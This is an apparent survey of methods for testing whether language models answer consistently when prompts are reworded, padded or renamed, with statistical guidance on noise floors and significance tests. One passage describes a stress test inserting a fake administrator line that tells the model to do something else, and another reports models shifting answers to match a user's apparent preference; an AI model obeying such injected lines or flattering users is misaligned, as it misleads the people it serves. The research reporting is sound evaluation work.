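Changing the numbers in a problem can change its answer even when the method stays the same. Suppose Ruth is 3 cm taller than Omar, who is 5 cm taller than Lena, so Ruth is 8 cm taller than Lena. If a tester replaces 3 and 5 with 17 and 48, the method is still addition but the answer becomes 65 cm. This is a structure-preserving change, and it weakens the argument in two ways. First, the tester can no longer find errors without an answer key, because replies of 8 and 64 don't contradict each other, even though 64 is wrong. Second, because the correct answer changes, the tester can't count flips and can only compare accuracies, which also depend on difficulty. Adding 17 and 48 involves carrying a digit, so a model that uses the right method both times may still make more mistakes on the second version. Researchers disagree about GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test with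 new numbers, partly for this reason.

### Checking that a version asks the same thing

A tester can decide which versions to admit in four steps.

1. Solve the new version from scratch, with a program if possible and otherwise by hand.
2. Check that the original and the new version entail each other, meaning that whenever one description is true, so is the other.
3. Have several people judge a random sample, and report how often they agree.
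4. Discard ambiguous versions, and report how many there were.

Solving the problem again matters because automatically generated versions sometimes come with wrong answer keys. The entailment check has to run in both directions. Some paraphrases in Thomas and Thomas's study turned "if" into "exactly when", which makes a stronger claim that still entails the original. Checking only whether the paraphrase entails the original would miss this change. Golsefid's automatic check ran only in that direction, though a language model also judged whether each paraphrase kept its meaning. Added text is an exception to the two-way check. The height question can't entail that Paul has a bicycle, so someone has to judge separately whether the addition is irrelevant.

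Some rewordings that look harmless change what a question asks. *BiAxisBias* (2026) used five wordings to ask models whether they agreed with a statement. It excluded words such as "true" and "acceptable" because asking whether a statement is true or acceptable is different from asking whether the model agrees with it.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the third step in *Brittlebench*. They checked the four changes most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each change on each of six exams, three experts judged 35 examples and a language model judged 100. The experts agreed with one another 89% of the time, and the language model agreed with them 94% of the time. The model found only five damaged questions among 2,400. In those five, the change had altered a critical word or symbol, for example by splitting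 the phrase "greater than".

Damage that rare cannot explain a drop in accuracy of several points. But the judges checked only whether each question still had the same answer and contained everything needed to find it, so a question could pass and still be much harder to read.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase

Brittlebench applies 15 changes in four groups. Word-level changes add typos or spaces, delete function words, and split or merge words. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Added context includes a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on the six exams, all multiple-choice. The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the models lost under the worst change in each group.

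| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Because these are worst cases, they overstate the typical effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the researchers inserted runs of spaces, but an average of 3.2 points across the six word-level changes. The noise was also heavy. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, and a run of up to ten spaces followed about one character in ten. Accuracy under such conditions partly reflects how well a model reads damaged text, which is useful in practice but different from reasoning.

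Paraphrasing comes closest to asking the same question in other words, and it hurt performance the least for every model in the table except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

Putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt caused the largest loss in the table, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points, from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the same change left accuracy at 10.7%, far below what guessing would score. The scoring program only accepted answers inside a special tag, so many replies probably contained no answer it could read. Similarly, on a programming benchmark, models copied the broken words into their code, where a variable called "numbe r" stops a program from running even if its logic is sound.

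Under typos, missing function words and extra spaces, letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also found that a single change reordered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. They ran each version only once, so they cannot say how often rerunning the same version would also have reordered it. *BiAxisBias* compared rewording with exact repetition, using eight models and 40 statements. Two wordings of a question produced different answers 7.0% of the time and two identical calls did so 4.2% of the time, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording was noise.

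### Seven kinds of stress on the same 100 problems

Golsefid had a language model rewrite the 100 school mathematics problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on, at five levels of severity. Of the 5,673 candidate rewrites, 4,473 passed the automatic checks. Golsefid names as a limitation that nobody checked a sample by hand.

The study's main score, called stability, is the share of right answers weighted by how much of the text changed. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the fraction of the characters that changed, then

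stability = Σ(c × m) / Σm.

A version with 40% of its text changed counts four times as much as one with 10% changed. The first row of the table gives plain accuracy on the original problems, and the other rows give stability.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
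| Typos and similar noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Non-essential background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

All four models are old by now, but the two strongest stayed within three points of their original accuracy under the five content-free changes (the first five in the table). Of the weaker two, GPT-4o mini lost more than 20 points with extra text, and Phi-4-mini lost 25 with noise.

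Conflicting instructions hurt every model's performance, but they are not meaningless changes. The harshest versions add a line, supposedly from an administrator, telling the model to do something else. The numbers in the problem are the same, but the model now has to decide whom to obey. The seventh kind of change makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to point that out. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini pointed it out only 7% to 8% of the time. These questions are all at the highest severity level and are the main reason o4-mini's overall accuracy falls to 65% there, so that fall is weak evidence of how meaningless changes affect the model.

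### Antonyms and "right?" in yes/no questions

A small change in the wording of a yes/no question can reverse the correct answer or reveal what the user believes. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of synonyms, antonyms, phrases used to seek agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question included a phrase used to seek agreement, and antonyms were especially likely to make models inconsistent. An earlier version, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), traced these tendencies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced these tendencies.

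Replacing a word with its antonym changes the meaning of a question. "Is Omar taller than Lena?" and "Is Omar shorter than Lena?" need opposite replies if their heights differ, so the tester has to reverse one reply before comparing them. Two replies of "yes" always contradict each other, but two replies of "no" may be consistent because Omar and Lena could be the same height. Antonyms therefore make a fair test only where exactly one of the two words must apply, as with "odd" and "even" for whole numbers.

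A model may also tend to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models lean towards "no", whereas people tend to agree. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) asked 14 models to judge material under both a positive and a negative phrasing, and found that some model families lean towards agreement and others towards rejection. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) points out that "no" is a verdict, a word and usually the last option listed, so testing a single phrasing cannot show which of the three influenced the model.

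Such a habit can produce very high flip rates. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, with nine versions of each question. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario (0.4%) produced the same judgement in every version. Random yes-or-no answers would agree about as often, but a model that always says "no" would also be inconsistent, because some versions contain a negation that reverses the question.

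Phrases that seek agreement are harder to classify. Adding "right?" to "Omar is taller than Lena" doesn't change who is taller, so the phrase is content-free in a question that gives all the facts. But if a user asks about their own street or taste, their apparent belief is evidence about the answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied such phrases with 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The table shows how often the models said yes, on average.

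| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Under the first wording, "right?" tended to raise agreement in older models and lower it in newer ones. In another of Parikh's tests, the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those in which "right?" had lowered it most. Both prompts reveal the same preference, so the models were reacting to how the user expressed it. This counts against the explanation that newer models have learned to discount what the user wants to hear.

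The size of the effect also depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. "Right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" but by only about 1 point when the neutral question named both options. A tester who tries only one neutral wording could therefore report a large effect or almost none.

### Disguised planning problems

New names are the safest change in the first table, and they have produced some of the most dramatic results. In 2024, *A Peek into Token Bias* turned name changes into a statistical test, using syllogisms and problems like the Linda problem, in which people wrongly judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers changed words that don't affect the logic, such as the name, and compared a model's results on matched pairs of problems. They took a systematic difference as evidence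 against genuine reasoning. But the name "Linda" may also trigger recall of published discussions of the problem, so a fall in accuracy without the name may only show that recall had helped the model.

Planning problems allow a stricter test, because a program can carry out the model's plan and check whether it works. In Blocksworld, a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, includes Blocksworld in plain English and in a disguised form called Mystery Blocksworld. This is the disguise as it appears in the team's later paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024).

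| Original | Disguised |
|---|---|
| Pick up, put down | Attack, Succumb |
| Stack, unstack | Overcome, Feast |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | Craves |

The rule for putting down a block now reads roughly: Succumb requires Pain, and afterwards Province, Planet and Harmony are true and Pain is false. The prompt gives every rule, so the puzzle has the same solutions as before.

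Older models did very badly on the rewritten puzzles. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave several models 300 puzzles in both forms. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% on the original puzzles to 18% on the rewritten ones, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 40% to 2%. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 96% to 35%.

One objection is that names like these replace a familiar word with a misleading one, so the model has to keep ignoring what "attack" normally means. Kharlapenko and colleagues found support for this when they tried 15 sets of names on the same puzzles. QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, and was lowest when the new names formed a coherent story, such as a court case or a year of gardening, or came in natural pairs such as "open" and "close". Because accuracy varied this much between sets that were all equally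 irrelevant to the solution, a result from one set is only weak evidence about renaming in general.

Changing the names in a problem can lower a model's performance even when the model can work out the original names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), names chosen to mislead caused a steep drop in performance, particularly on Blocksworld, although o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could mostly translate the names back when asked. A tester can separate difficulty with the names from difficulty with planning by having a model translate the names first and then plan with the originals.

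Another way to answer the objection is to use random strings, which remove the familiar meaning without adding a misleading one. Comparing a model's results on random strings with its results on ordinary names shows how much it gained from familiar words, and comparing them with its results on misleading names shows how much harm the wrong associations do. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared ordinary names with meaningless ones by replacing a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld puzzles given to Qwen 2.5 72B.

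| Names replaced | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The model solved 27 puzzles with ordinary names and 16 without them, although each puzzle's shortest solution was the same length in both versions. The ordinary names evidently helped the model, even though the rules alone were enough to solve every puzzle.

The same test gives very different results for stronger models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains and replaced every name with a random string. Some of the problems had hundreds of blocks.

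| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planning program, which names cannot affect, solved 234 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 without familiar words, which is evidence against concluding from GPT-4.1's score of zero that language models only match such words.

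Recognising the original problems does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance held up when they were disguised. The model recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, but the number of problems it solved fell by seven both in those four (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134). Random strings are still not a perfectly neutral control. Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld when the names were random strings, and then solved the puzzles with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other disguises.

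### Renamed games

In games, a change of names can easily be confused with a change of task. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered two well-known games in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this study, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 1. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

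| Game | Alteration | Best strategy in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Call the actions "stag" and "hare" | Unchanged apart from the names |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Make joint cooperation pay more than defecting alone | Depends on what the other player does |
| Rock–paper–scissors | Let rock beat paper, paper beat scissors and scissors beat rock | Still to play each action a third of the time |
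| Rock–paper–scissors | Triple the stakes when rock meets paper | To play scissors more often |

Only the first and third alterations leave the content of the problem unchanged. The third amounts to swapping the names "rock" and "paper", though this may not be obvious. It is an especially misleading renaming because the new rules contradict those of a well-known game.

Tripling the stakes between rock and paper changes the solution. At equilibrium, all three actions must earn the same average payoff, which is zero in this game. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Rock loses 3 points to paper and wins 1 from scissors, so s = 3p. Scissors loses 1 to rock and wins 1 from paper, so r = p. The best mix is 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. A model that still plays each action a third of the time has failed to adapt, though the same behaviour would be correct in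 the renamed game.

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models, which ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, respond poorly to changed incentives and generalise poorly to unfamiliar versions. Only the renamed games test consistency in the sense used here, and the comparison is clearest against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Against a program that always defects, a player can earn at most 32 points in 16 rounds, whatever the actions are called. With the ordinary names, most models scored about 30. Mistral Large averaged between 18.6 and 29.8 points depending on the style of prompt, so a drop of a few points after renaming would be weak evidence that the new names affected its play.

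## Measuring a change and telling it from chance

The results of a test form a grid with a row for each question, a column for each version of the prompt, and the model's answer in each cell. The share of correct answers in a column is the model's accuracy on that version, and each row shows whether the model kept its answer across versions. Different summaries of the same grid can give opposite impressions of a model. Some of the variation across columns would appear even if every column used the same version.

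### Four measures of consistency

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy swing | Highest accuracy in any setting minus the lowest |
| Flip rate | Share of questions with at least two different answers |
| Agreement across versions | Share of pairs of versions with the same answer, averaged over questions |
| Right-in-every-version rate | Share of questions with the right answer in all versions |

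*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) calls the accuracy swing "performance spread", and *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) calls agreement "consistency rate".

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in one version. The next table shows four things that could happen in another version.

| What changes | Accuracy | Swing | Flip rate | Right in every version |
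|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80%, then 80% | 0 points | 0% | 80% |
| 10 answers go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right | 80%, then 80% | 0 points | 20% | 70% |
| 20 answers go from right to wrong | 80%, then 60% | 20 points | 20% | 60% |
| 20 wrong answers change to other wrong answers | 80%, then 80% | 0 points | 20% | 80% |

The flip rate is 20% in three of the rows, but only one of them has a swing. The last row illustrates Chatterjee and colleagues' objection that measures based on accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time.

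With two versions, agreement is 100% minus the flip rate. With more versions, agreement also depends on how the answers are split. If a model answers the height question with Omar three times and Lena once, three of the six pairs of versions match, so agreement is 50%. If it gives each name twice, only two pairs match, and agreement is 33%. Both cases count as one flipped question. Agreement is also better for comparing studies with different numbers of versions, because extra versions can only raise the flip rate and lower the right-in-every-version rate.

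Changes that cancel out are common in practice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each in its original wording and in several paraphrases. They marked every reply right or wrong, or "not attempted" if the model declined to answer a factual question. They compared the mark for the original wording with the most common mark across all wordings. The table gives some of their results for TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions, and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

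| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common mark | Original mark differs from most common | Marks not all the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |

These marks change when a model switches between a wrong answer and no answer, but not when it switches from one wrong answer to another. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 1.7B was right about 1% of the time, yet its marks varied on 47% of the questions. Most of those changes were presumably between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

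Faghih and colleagues also use "flip rate" in a narrower sense, for the share of originally right answers that become wrong and for the share of originally wrong answers that become right. If 10 of 80 right answers become wrong and 10 of 20 wrong answers become right, these rates are 12.5% and 50%, while the flip rate over all 100 questions is 20%. Anyone comparing published flip rates therefore has to check which questions are in the denominator.

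### How far apart identical settings can score

Suppose a tester runs 24 settings with 100 fresh questions in each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

The best and worst of 24 draws from a normal distribution lie 3.9 standard deviations apart on average. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a tester should therefore expect an accuracy swing of about 15.6 points even if the settings make no difference.

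A consistency test normally reuses the same questions, which reduces the noise. Suppose the model always gets 70 of the 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its true accuracy is still 80%, but only the 20 uncertain questions can change the score. The standard deviation of the score is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2 points, and the average gap between the best and worst of 24 settings falls to about 8.7 points.

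| Identical settings | Average gap, in standard deviations | Fresh questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 2.06 | 8.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 12 | 3.26 | 13.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 24 | 3.90 | 15.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 72 | 4.78 | 19.1 points | 10.7 points |

An accuracy swing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many settings and questions were used. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, in the same proportions, the gaps for 24 settings shrink to 4.9 and 2.8 points. Statistical reanalyses of GSM-Symbolic rely on calculations like these.

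Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation in this example. Data noise comes from drawing one set of questions instead of another, and prediction noise comes from running the model again on the same questions. Their variances per question, 0.11 for data noise and 0.05 for prediction noise, add up to the 0.16 in the calculation with fresh questions. With reused questions, only the 0.05 from prediction noise affects comparisons between settings.

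### Repeated runs set the noise floor

The 20 uncertain questions are invented. To find out how uncertain a real model is, the tester has to run the same prompt several times. With only one run in each setting, the tester cannot separate the effect of the setting from variation that would have occurred anyway.

This variation can be large even when accuracy barely changes. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models answered each question in MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of MMLU, ten times with the question unchanged. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and counted an answer as stable if the model gave it in at least nine of the ten runs.

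| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs | Questions with a stable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 48.5% | 0.2 points | 74% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 46.5% | 0.3 points | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 0.1 points | 96% |
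| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 0.1 points | 87% |

If a tester had reordered the options between runs, the small models' unstable answers would have looked like an effect of the order. Newer models such as GPT-6 Luna also change many answers when a question is repeated unchanged. At the lower temperature, DeepSeek 7B gave stable but wrong answers to 33% of the questions.

The baseline needs as many runs as the test has versions. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the chance that it gives both is 50% in two runs, 87.5% in four and nearly 100% in 24. The 20 uncertain questions in the example would produce a flip rate of 10%, 17.5% or 20%, depending only on the number of runs. A tester who compares four option orders with two plain repeats could mistake this difference for an order effect.

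Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language model served as a judge, sorting cases into categories. Two repeats at temperature zero matched on 96.7% and 93.3% of its outcome labels. The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

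Correcting for chance agreement matters when one answer dominates. Two unrelated judges that each say "yes" 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. For the judge in the study, kappa was 0.95 and 0.91 on plain repeats but 0.68 after the researchers reworded the prompt. It fell to 0.57 when they replaced the category names with codes. This last change was not strictly meaningless, because the names carried some meaning.

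A comparison with the noise floor has to use the same unit on both sides. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling software tools. They ran the original prompts ten times at temperature zero and also tried four harmless changes, such as removing extra spaces. They report that the changes produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as plain repeats. But this ratio compares the changes' effect on single tasks with the repeats' effect on the average score over all 150. An average over 150 tasks varies about 12 times less than a single result, since √150 is about 12. They also measured the repeats on single tasks, which allows a fair comparison.

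| Model | Standard deviation on one task, plain repeats | Standard deviation on one task, changed prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 to 5 points | 16 points | 3 to 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 to 11 points | 10 points | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 points | 19 points | 1.7 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the changed prompts added no visible variation beyond the noise floor.

Subtracting the noise floor can reverse which of two models looks more stable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two wordings of the instructions, and repeated each wording once. When rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku gave the same rating 79.2% of the time after rewording and 99.8% of the time on a plain repeat, so rewording lowered its agreement by about 20.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating only 61.6% of the time after rewording,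 but only 67.0% of the time on a plain repeat. Rewording therefore lowered its agreement by 5.4 points, a drop the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The subtraction can also make a judge that often disagrees with itself look insensitive to wording, because its agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on a task where its agreement on plain repeats is below 90%.

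### Testing a difference between two settings

When two settings use the same questions, the tester can analyse the change in each question's result instead of comparing two overall scores. Both scores depend on how hard the questions are, and this paired analysis removes the variation they share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model in two settings.

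Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 with the options in their original order and 70 in a new order. It loses 18 right answers and gains 8. McNemar's test uses only these 26 changed results. If the new order had no overall effect on accuracy, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of eight or fewer gains among 26 changes would then be 0.038, and doubling it to allow for a change in either direction gives p = 0.076. This ten-point gap is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level.

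A common approximation leads to a different conclusion. It divides the net loss by the square root of the number of changes, giving 10/√26 = 1.96, or p = 0.0499. The exact calculation is safer when few results change, so *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used it throughout. The tester should choose the method before seeing the results.

A confidence interval gives more information than the p-value. The standard error of the ten-point drop is about 5 points with pairing and 6.1 without. With pairing, the approximate 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points, so the data are compatible with either almost no effect or a very large one.

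McNemar's test measures only whether losses outnumber gains. Ten losses and ten gains give p = 1, even though 20 answers changed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the change must have caused those 20 flips, whatever the p-value. If its answers vary between runs, the tester can run the original prompt twice and the changed prompt once, then record for each question whether the second answer to the original differs from the first, and whether the answer to the changed prompt does. If the change had no effect, the two differences would be equally likely, so the exact McNemar test can compare how often each occurs.

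### Testing many settings

With 24 settings, a tester can compare 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. If none of the settings matters and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 14 pairs will still look significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For 276 pairs, the limit is 0.00018. An exact paired test can reach this limit with as few as 14 changed results, if all change in the same direction. If the tester decides in advance to compare each of the other 23 settings only with the original, the limit rises to 0.0022, and ten such changes are enough.

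Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and rejects at least as many hypotheses. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The method remains valid when the tests depend on one another (*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, 2026). This matters here because every comparison with the original order reuses that order's answers.

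The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. The tester again sorts the p-values, finds the largest one within its limit, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The table shows the results of applying the three methods to four invented p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
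|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.016 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A Bonferroni or Holm correction suits a claim that rests on a particular comparison, while false-discovery control suits a search for settings worth a closer look. Bellibatlu and colleagues use Holm for their four main claims about tasks and Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false-discovery rate, for the many results on individual judges.

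Before comparing pairs of settings, the tester can check whether any of them differ. For right-or-wrong results on the same questions, the usual overall test is Cochran's Q, a special case of the Friedman test. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) used a Friedman test on 32 combinations of models and settings, then compared all 496 pairs with a follow-up test that adjusts for the number of comparisons. About 71% of the pairs differed significantly. In the paper's t-tests, about 95% did, but those tests treat 100 resamples of the same replies as 100 new measurements. Drawing more resamples would make even a tiny difference significant without adding any information.

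Another overall test uses the accuracy swing. If the setting has no effect, a question's results could have appeared in any order across the settings. A program can shuffle each question's results among the settings thousands of times and recompute the swing each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a swing at least as large as the observed swing.

This procedure avoids the easy mistake of picking the best and worst of 24 settings and testing them as if they were the only two. Chance alone produces an average gap of 3.9 standard deviations of a single score. In an ordinary test of two settings, a gap that size gives p = 0.006, so noise would typically look like strong evidence. To be significant at the 5% level, the swing has to exceed about 5.1 standard deviations. In the example, that is about 20 points with fresh questions and 11 with reused ones. A tester who wants to make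 a claim about the worst setting in particular can also test it again on new questions.

### Several answers to the same question

Asking 100 questions in 24 versions each produces 2,400 answers, but these give less information than answers to 2,400 separate questions. If a tester treated the answers in the noise example as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 0.8 points for the overall accuracy. The correct figure is 3.3 points, because the test covers only 100 questions, and a different hundred could be easier or harder.

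Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating all the answers to one source question as a group. The same correction applies to questions that share a text or are translations of one another. Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. The tester can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data and recomputes the result. Each sample must be drawn as whole source questions with all their versions, because drawing single answers would again treat them as independent.

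Models can form groups too, because models from the same company share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested came from one company. The effect of rewording exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 points on all four tasks when they treated the judges as independent, but on only two when they grouped the judges by company.

A mixed model, a regression that allows for such groups, can estimate several sources of variation at once. It treats each result as a sum:

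result = overall average + question + version + (question × version) + run.

The question term reflects how hard a question is. The version term raises or lowers all questions together and so creates an accuracy swing. The combined term covers versions that help on some questions and hurt on others, which creates flips that cancel out. The run term is the noise floor. If N questions each appear in V versions with R runs per version, the variance of the overall average is

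σ²(question)/N + σ²(version)/V + σ²(question × version)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR).

This is a simplified form of the equation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Adding questions reduces every term except the one for versions, so even a very large exam can still give a misleading score if it uses only one wording. On MMLU, however, Messing found that all the terms involving prompts together made up only 2.7% of the variance of the average, while differences between questions made up about 80%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The share can be this small even when many answers flip, because the flips can cancel out.

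A tester who runs each version only once cannot separate the combined term from the run term. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Romanou and colleagues attributed up to half of a model's variance in performance to content-free changes. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so that share includes the noise floor and is only an upper limit. The size of the run term can depend on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated runs accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in fluency.

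Right-or-wrong results call for a generalised mixed model, which adds its terms on the log-odds scale to keep predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, compares such models with plain averages. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. Differences between questions add uncertainty only to the estimate for the wider range.

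### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above 5% does not establish that a model is consistent, because the test may have been too small to detect a real effect. The chance of detecting an effect of a given size is the test's power. In Miller's formula, simplified for one run per version, the number of questions needed for 80% power at the 5% level is about

n = 7.85 × D / δ²,

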